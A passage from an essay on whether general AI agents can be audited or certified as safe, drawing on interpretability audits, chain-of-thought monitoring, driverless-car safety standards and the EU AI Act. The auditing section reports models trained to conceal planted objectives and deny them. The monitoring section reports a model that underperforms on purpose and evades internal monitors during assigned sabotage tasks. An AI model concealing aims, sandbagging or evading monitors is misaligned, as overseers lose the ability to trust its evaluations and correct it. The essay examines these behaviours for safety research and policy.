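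People also know much more about each other than about AI. *Concept Alignment* (2024) uses an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing at more rabbits won't settle which. In practice, the linguist assumes that the speaker divides up the world much as other people do. *Concept Alignment* asks whether we can assume the same when we interpret an AI's words. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's work on the strange combinations of abilities in AI systems suggests that we should be careful about making that assumption.

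*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* takes the middle position that a model can learn what is essential to a task from a finite sample, which explains why it behaves correctly in cases similar to its training. But that doesn't justify expecting its words to keep the same meaning in every kind of case. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, a more hopeful speaker accepts that a system can look good but be brittle, and points out that researchers have made progress on this with image classifiers. She isn't answering Arvan, but her point counts against him because people can, to some extent, study and change how a network handles new cases, as randomising 2% of CoinRun levels showed.

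Arvan's argument is weaker when he extends it from tests to research on the inside of models. Test results leave open which function a network has learned, but its parameters, together with the program that runs them, determine how likely each output is for every possible input. A system that starts lying on a certain date has to get the date from somewhere and respond to it. Someone who understood the network completely could find that step before the date arrived. Nobody understands a large network that well, but Arvan's argument doesn't show that nobody ever could.

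He could reply that researchers usually decide what part of a network represents by watching when it becomes active. If a part is active during every honest answer they examine, it might represent honesty, or only honesty while the system lacks power. This is the same problem as Quine's rabbit, and it is a fair objection to many current methods.

Arvan concludes that society should control AI as it controls people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But anyone who relies on deterrence has to predict how an agent will respond to it in new circumstances. If finite evidence can't support such predictions, it can't show that deterrence will work. Policing can still correct an agent after a small offence, but that doesn't help if the first offence is a catastrophe.

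### What auditors have found inside models

Researchers disagree about how well people will learn to interpret neural networks. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for more interpretability research and hoped it would produce something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied the following month, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that years of trying to explain networks through their internal mechanisms had failed to shed light on AI behaviour. They noted that Google DeepMind had recently given such work a lower priority.

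One way to measure progress is an *auditing game*, in which researchers plant something in a model and see whether others can find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found the objective without knowing beforehand what it was. They contrast this with a game run by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models from their inputs and outputs alone.

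Three successes out of four show that people can sometimes discover an aim that a model conceals. But this was one model with one planted objective, and an auditor can't learn from the result how much to trust a search that finds nothing.

AuditBench also tested this, using 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The models had also been trained not to confess. The auditor, another AI called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten guesses to be right.

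Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It had a second model write many varied openings for texts, and the audited model continued them outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that examined or altered the network's internal activity did less well. They helped with some models, but one meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. It often led models to claim faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

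Results also depended on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a harmful hidden aim, and an audit finds 58% of such aims with no false alarms. It will clear the 900 harmless models and 42 harmful ones, so about 4.5% of the cleared models will be harmful. If it finds only 22.2% of the harmful aims, that share will be about 8%. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want a procedure that never calls an AI safe unless it is, which would require the share to be zero.

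Real audits could do better than those in AuditBench, because each AuditBench run was short and used a fairly small model as the auditor. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually, so real audits could also do worse. Most of the planted behaviours are also habits rather than aims, and knowing that a purchasing agent flatters people doesn't reveal what it would do with access to the company's bank account.

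### Does looking inside also need the right inputs?

A network has internal activity only while it is processing an input, so an auditor who wants to examine that activity has to choose one. Three of the AuditBench tools analysed the network's activity on the same 50 general prompts. None of the internal tools helped the auditor find the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. A tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Many of the invented users said they worked for Anthropic, so the auditor knew what to test.

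But an input can sometimes reveal a behaviour without triggering it. One planted behaviour was to criticise AI regulation when a user mentioned specific legislation. On one version of this model, the auditor succeeded in one of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in eight when it could also use a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a network's activity into patterns that people can try to label. The general prompts produced patterns related to regulation and criticism of government, and the auditor followed them up with questions. Inspection can therefore reveal something about how a model behaves on inputs that auditors haven't tried, but nobody has shown how much.

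Auditors can start by comparing parameters, which doesn't require choosing inputs. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that subtracts a model's parameters before extra training from its parameters afterwards, then isolates the main direction of change. This requires an earlier version of the model, preferably one that people trust. If an aim developed throughout training, there may be no such version. The auditor must still work out what the change does, usually by running the model on some inputs.

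### Reading the agent's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A second system can monitor these steps and raise an alarm if, for example, the purchasing agent writes that it will hide a payment from the auditors. The monitor runs in whatever situation the agent is in, so nobody has to anticipate it. This makes monitoring a useful response to premise 4, but the warning comes while the agent is working, and step 5 is about what anyone can check before the agent starts.

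The method also depends on the written steps revealing what the agent is about to do. Gizmodo notes that a 2025 paper co-authored by several OpenAI researchers called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that the new model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed report, which calls the decrease "substantial".

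When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out assigned sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The findings mostly concern what Astra can do when told to evade monitors, so they aren't evidence that it would try to evade them without being told.

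OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags were based partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less, rather than because it behaves better. OpenAI says the results show that it is important to develop ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

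Later models may write down less of their reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), safety researchers were alarmed by reports that Astra uses a *looped transformer*. This design passes information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more work without writing it out. The researchers feared that other companies would take the design further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think Astra's own reasoning had become harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

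## Can a general agent be certified as safe?

None of the evidence described so far is complete, but authorities regularly approve aircraft and medicines on incomplete evidence. To certify a system, an assessor only has to judge that it is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers already make this kind of judgement about driverless cars, which also operate in an open world.

### The edge of a driverless car's domain

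The carmaker first states the car's operational design domain. Suppose it says the car will drive without a human only on mapped streets in one city, at up to 50 km/h, in dry weather or moderate rain, and when it can see at least 150 metres ahead.

One evening, fog forms while the car is carrying a passenger. When visibility falls to 200 metres, the car stops accepting new passengers. At 150 metres, it turns into a side street, parks and calls for help. At 50 km/h, with half a second to react and firm braking, the car needs about 31 metres to stop, so it could stop in time in much thicker fog. The company chose 150 metres because the sensors may misjudge fog and the car needs time to find somewhere to park.

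ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft of an international standard, calls this kind of response a *fallback*, and the state the car tries to reach a *minimal risk condition*. The draft's examples of when a car needs a fallback include leaving the domain and ice blocking a sensor. The fallback can fail if the car drives into a fog bank before it has time to park, or if the sensors measure 300 metres of visibility when there are 50. Parking can also cause harm, as when stationary robotaxis got in the way of San Francisco's fire crews. The company therefore has to show that the fallback is safe too.

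The domain statement doesn't list what can happen inside the domain. On a mapped street in moderate rain, the car may come across a mattress, a film crew or a loose horse. Premise 4 is therefore true of driverless cars even within their domains, and their engineers have had to find a way to work with it.

ISO published the final standard in 2022 as ISO 21448. It deals with hazards that arise without a fault, because the specification left something out or the system can't perform well enough. (A companion standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults.) The radar at Thule is an example of such a hazard, since it was working properly when it reported the moon as an attack.

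The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are safe or unsafe and whether the engineers know about them. A green light on a dry day is known and safe. Low sun that blinds the camera is known and unsafe until the engineers add another sensor or exclude those conditions from the domain. Dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of are unknown and unsafe. According to Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, engineers try above all to reduce this area by discovering such scenarios.

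Engineers aren't expected to find every hazardous scenario, so the standard has separate clauses on estimating the remaining risk from unknown ones and on watching for problems once the cars are in use. According to the 2021 draft, a company could base its limit for acceptable risk on traffic statistics, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres. It can then compare its own cars with that limit, because the domain keeps driving fairly similar from month to month. The domain statement can't replace a list of situations, but it helps make a sample of drives good evidence about later ones.

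### The argument an assessor reads

The company presents its evidence in a safety case. The main claim might be that the car is safe enough to carry passengers in its domain without a driver. To support it, the company has to show that the car drives well enough inside the domain, notices when it is about to leave, and can then stop safely, and that the company will find out about problems it missed. Each claim rests on evidence, such as test drives in fog, and on assumptions, such as that a remote worker answers within a minute. An assessor can reject the whole case because one assumption is false.

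UL, an American standards organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020 to set out what such a case must cover. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes it as a 281-page document about the quality of the safety argument. "We're not standardizing the product," said Philip Koopman, then chief technology officer of Edge Case Research, which worked with UL on the standard. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision.

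The standard requires a company to address risk analysis, testing, data integrity, interaction with people and many other topics. But UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and expects design teams to add to the standard's lists of things to consider.

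This is a sensible way to deal with an open world, because it doesn't assume that anyone has a complete list. It also makes the result depend heavily on the assessor, because the people who write a safety case usually want approval for their product, and an omission is harder to notice than a false statement.

A company could write a safety case for a general agent too. Some claims might not need a domain. If a language model knows too little chemistry to help anyone make a nerve agent, it can't help in any situation. Developers can support such a claim by trying hard to get the information out of the model, although the claim stops being true when a later version learns more chemistry. But most of the purchasing agent's possible mistakes involve things it has to be able to do, such as paying people. The safety case would need something like a domain to cover those mistakes.

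### Khlaaf's proposal

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, proposed extending operational design domains to general AI. She argues that a general model has too many applications for anyone to feasibly assess its risks without a defined domain. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task, and instead proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

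Her domains have five categories:

- the application, with 17 areas such as law, human health and finance
- the users and other people involved, including the people whose data trained the model
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or source code
- protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability
- the assets at stake, such as money, data and equipment

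Assessors go through the combinations and list the hazards they think of. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data contained too few people with darker skin, so it may mistake their cancers for something harmless. Assessors give each hazard a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and a letter for frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The developers reduce the worst risks, rate the hazards again and repeat the process.

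For the purchasing agent, an assessor might record that a forged invoice could lead the agent to pay a criminal. The application is commerce, the vector is input data and the asset is money. A moderate financial loss has severity 3, and the code is 3C if such losses would happen occasionally. The company then requires a phone call before any payment to a new account, and the code becomes 3D because such losses should now be rare.

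The method makes it harder to forget whole groups of people or parts of the system. But the step from C to D requires knowing how often the agent would be fooled. Khlaaf doesn't cover how to estimate likelihoods in her paper and calls it an open problem, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, but not what.

Khlaaf's categories also serve a different purpose from the driverless car's limits. A car can measure visibility and park when it gets too low, but an agent can't measure whether it is still in "Manufacturing and Commerce", and the category wouldn't show whether an order is safe. Khlaaf encourages developers to add finer categories for their own field. For an agent, most of the work would be finding categories that software can check.

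She also points out that safety engineers look for harm a system could do while meeting its specification, so a system that does exactly what its makers intended can still be unsafe. Suppose the purchasing agent is truly trying to get the lowest price and drives a small supplier out of business. An audit of its aims would find nothing wrong unless the auditors also asked who might suffer if it succeeded.

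### Drawing the boundary from data

Engineers could let records of past operation determine the boundary. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe a method developed at the German Aerospace Center. They treat each recorded situation as a point whose coordinates are measurements. For a new situation x, they calculate a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each of the N recorded points, and combine the scores as

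*α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))*

Two recorded points that each give a score of 0.5 produce a combined score of 0.75. The new situation counts as inside the domain if the combined score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using recorded situations they had held back.

They tested the method on two parts of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, using 622,110 recorded situations for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. Experts had already defined the correct domain, so the researchers could check the results. More than 99% of the test situations that the method accepted were inside the domain. But it rejected about 41% of the situations inside the vertical domain and 54% of those inside the horizontal one, because the records contained few or no situations like them.

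A method that errs mainly by rejecting safe situations is useful for certification, but Christensen and colleagues warn that their boundary shows only where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the records include dangerous situations that nobody has labelled as such, those situations end up inside the domain. They also didn't test what happens when conditions change after the boundary is drawn. They recommend using the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case.

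The method needs coordinates in which similar situations lie close together. For aircraft, positions and speeds can serve as these coordinates. An order for pumps has a price and a delivery date, but a forged invoice may have exactly the same values for both as a real one.

A boundary also leaves out how common each situation inside it is. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes how to add this information for driverless trains. The modeller divides the tracks, signals, weather and other vehicles into classes, and specifies how common each class is and how one feature depends on another. Software then calculates the probability of each combination. A customer and a developer can use the model to agree on what a promise such as "the train detects 99.9999% of people on the track" means.

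Even with a perfect model of the domain, a certifier can set the wrong requirement. Suppose a detector must miss no more than about one person in 100 million. A detector that misses one in ten billion light-skinned people and two in 100 million dark-skinned people roughly meets this requirement on average, if the two groups are equally common. But it is 200 times as likely to miss a dark-skinned person as a light-skinned one. The certifier therefore has to identify the groups that matter and set a limit for each.

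### Boundaries for language-model agents

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a domain to agents built on language models. It defines the domain as a set of states of the world in which the agent is certified to act. The definition covers the physical surroundings, what the sensors can detect, the context (such as the time of day), who has authority over what, and social norms such as privacy. Outside the domain, the guarantees no longer apply, and the agent must switch to a more restricted plan or hand over control to a person.

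In their example, a robot in a care home has to visit three rooms. Before it sets off, one layer of software checks that its plan follows the instructions and the rules. Another checks the current state of the building, blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way, and makes the robot slow down in a dim corridor. A final layer controls its movements as it drives. If each layer does its job with probability at least 0.99, then

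*P(all three work) ≥ 1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.97*

This is true even if the failures are connected. But somebody has to establish the 0.99 for each layer, and Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such figures, and keeping them valid when conditions drift, as unsolved problems. Theirs is a position paper, so it doesn't test the whole design. The robot's surroundings are also unusually easy to check, since care-home staff can mark Room 15 as closed. A general agent would also have to deal with facts that nobody has marked for it, such as that a supplier is about to go bankrupt.

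Rules about an agent's own actions are easier to enforce than rules about the world. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines 80 benchmarks that researchers use to judge how safe and secure agents are. About 61% stated no safety or security requirements for the agent, and 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five had precise rules for the agent as a whole, and all five were for agents with a restricted job. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules.

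Hong and colleagues then studied three restricted agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. They found that ordinary software could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. For 88 of those 93, simple checks were enough. For example, before the airline's agent cancels a ticket, a program can check that the ticket belongs to the customer and that the flight hasn't already left. When the rules appeared only in the agents' instructions, the agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. The checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues think one reason is that blocking an action prompts the agent to try something else.

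These results are encouraging for narrow agents, though they come from only three benchmarks, and a language model wrote the rules for the medical one. The other 26% of the requirements include a rule against offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks for it. Software couldn't enforce this rule because someone has to interpret the request. The developers could instead block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but then a customer who asks for their money back would get nothing.

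A restricted job doesn't guarantee clear rules either. Twenty of the 25 benchmarks for restricted agents had no precise rules for the agent as a whole. No sensible rule could fit one of them, in which the agent was supposed to refuse to say whether a potential customer was "qualified" when the question began "Considering recent discussions", but to answer when it began "After assessing recent discussions".

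### How wide can the domain be?

Suppose the company lets its agent order only parts in the catalogue, only from approved suppliers, at no more than 5% above the last price, with payment to an account it has used before. Every other order goes to a person. Software can check all four conditions, and an assessor can work through the classes of order that the agent is still allowed to place. If 70% of orders meet the conditions, the company saves a lot of work. But if a port strike cuts off the approved suppliers, the agent can't look for another one when the company could most use the help.

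The company could widen the domain to "any reliable supplier at a fair price". The agent could then deal with the strike, but no software can check whether a supplier is reliable. The assessor again needs to know everything that might affect the answer. Narrowing the domain makes assurance possible but gives up generality, and premise 4 applies again if the domain is as wide as the agent's abilities.

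Between these extremes, the company can allow new suppliers for orders under €500, or any supplier that another large customer has used for five years. Each extension is reasonable if software can check the condition and the agent has something safe to do when the condition isn't met. Often it can stop and ask a person. But if it has already cancelled the old supplier's contract and not yet signed the new one, stopping may leave the factory without parts. An agent's domain therefore has to specify not only which tasks it may start, but also where in a task it may stop.

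Khlaaf's compromise is to certify one use at a time. The same general model could have one approval for buying parts and another for answering customers, each with its own tools, rules and tests. This is probably the most practical approach. The makers still benefit from the model's generality because they don't have to build a new system for every job.

Approving each use separately doesn't show that the agent is safe across all of them, though. Twenty approved uses form 190 pairs, and an action that is harmless in one use can cause trouble in another. The agent might read a forged email while answering customers, remember the account number in it, and use that number the next day to pay a supplier. The company can prevent this by giving each use a separate memory and separate permissions, but it then has 20 narrow agents that share a model. An update to that model changes all 20 at once,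 so assessors have to decide which of the old tests still count.

Per-use certification also doesn't cover jobs that no one submitted for approval. People want a general agent partly so that they can give it such jobs.

### Doctors and pilots

A critic can reply that this reasoning would also rule out licensing doctors and pilots, who face the whole world too. No medical licensing exam covers every combination of illnesses a patient might have, and a pilot may meet weather, faults and passengers that no instructor imagined. Authorities license both anyway, so the critic would conclude that they should be able to license an agent.

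Professional licences also cover limited domains, which partly answers the critic. In the United States, a pilot without an instrument rating has to stay out of cloud, and an airline captain needs a separate rating for each type of large aircraft. Examinations are also only part of the evidence that someone is fit to hold a licence. Doctors spend years treating patients under supervision, and American airline pilots generally need 1,500 hours of flying experience. But the critic is right that a licence leaves a great deal to the holder's judgement, and that this usually works.

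Examiners can leave so much to judgement because they know how human abilities fit together, as the examiner in a driving test does. They can't assume that an AI system's abilities fit together in the same way. Examiners also have decades of records of how people who passed similar tests performed afterwards, whereas an agent may have been in use for only a few months when its makers replace it. Waymo's safety record shows that a machine can build up a long record quickly, but that record covers only driving.

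A doctor who harms a patient through carelessness can lose their licence, their income and their freedom. These threats don't deter every bad doctor, but they give most doctors a reason to be careful in situations that no rule covers. Nobody knows how to give an agent such a reason. A court can make the agent's developer pay compensation, and a developer that expects to pay will test more carefully. That helps with ordinary losses, but it does little for harm so large that the developer could never pay for it.

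People also act slowly. A doctor who picks up a dangerous habit and sees 20 patients a day will see 100 in a working week, and a pharmacist or colleague may notice the habit before the week ends. An agent that handles 100,000 requests an hour could make the same mistake in all of them before anyone reads the first complaint. Its owner can limit its speed, but speed is one of the main reasons for using it.

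The most important difference is probably that doctors make different mistakes from one another. Suppose each of 10,000 doctors independently has a 1% chance of a dangerous blind spot that the examination missed. About 100 of them will have one, and the chance that 200 or more do is practically zero. Suppose the same examination passes one AI model, which also has a 1% chance of a blind spot, and hospitals install 10,000 copies. The expected number of dangerous practitioners is again 100, but there is a 99% chance that none of the copies has the blind spot and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do.

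For harms that add up, such as wasted money, the two cases are equally bad on average. Copies of one agent are worse when hospitals have to cope with all the failures at once, or when patients could normally get a second opinion from a doctor with different weaknesses. Copies also help attackers, because a fraudster has to deceive each doctor separately but can practise on one copy of an agent until a trick works and then use it on the rest.

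Copying also has advantages for the certifier. With the effort it takes to examine 10,000 doctors, an authority could examine one model thousands of times as thoroughly. When someone discovers a blind spot, the developer may be able to correct every copy within a day, whereas a medical authority has to retrain doctors one by one, and some may forget what they were taught.

The comparison with doctors therefore shows that trust does not require checking every situation. It gives less support to licensing an agent because it passed an examination like a doctor's. The examination works for doctors because supervision, colleagues, courts and long experience supplement it. An authority could provide some of these for agents, for example by requiring a long period of supervised work and forbidding hospitals to rely on a single model.

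### What EU law asks of a general-purpose model

European Union lawmakers faced the same problem with the AI Act. For AI systems it classes as high-risk, the Act largely deals with one use at a time. Most of its requirements depend on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. High-risk purposes include choosing job applicants, assessing whether people can get credit and running critical infrastructure. The provider has to manage the risks of the intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, show that the system meets the requirements before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. This is close to what engineers do for a driverless car, with the intended purpose in place of roads and weather.

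According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act gives its provider separate duties, but meeting them does not certify that the model is safe for everything it can do. The provider must supply technical documentation, including information for companies that build the model into their own systems. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it, including with adversarial methods, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

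An accompanying voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, comes closer to a safety case. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to explain why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable, and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The chapter specifies a few risks for every such model, including help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Even if a company can't list the situations in which its model will be used, it can list some outcomes that would be unacceptable in any of them, though it may miss an important one.

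The two sets of duties meet when someone gives a general system a particular job. Buying pumps isn't a high-risk purpose under the Act. If the company starts using its purchasing agent to choose between job applicants, the purpose becomes high-risk, and the company can take on the legal duties of a provider. This rule works as long as a person decides on the new purpose. But suppose a manager tells the agent to get the warehouse painted, and the agent finds twelve self-employed painters, compares their histories and picks one. Selecting people for work is on the Act's list of high-risk purposes, but neither the developer nor the manager stated it as the agent's purpose.
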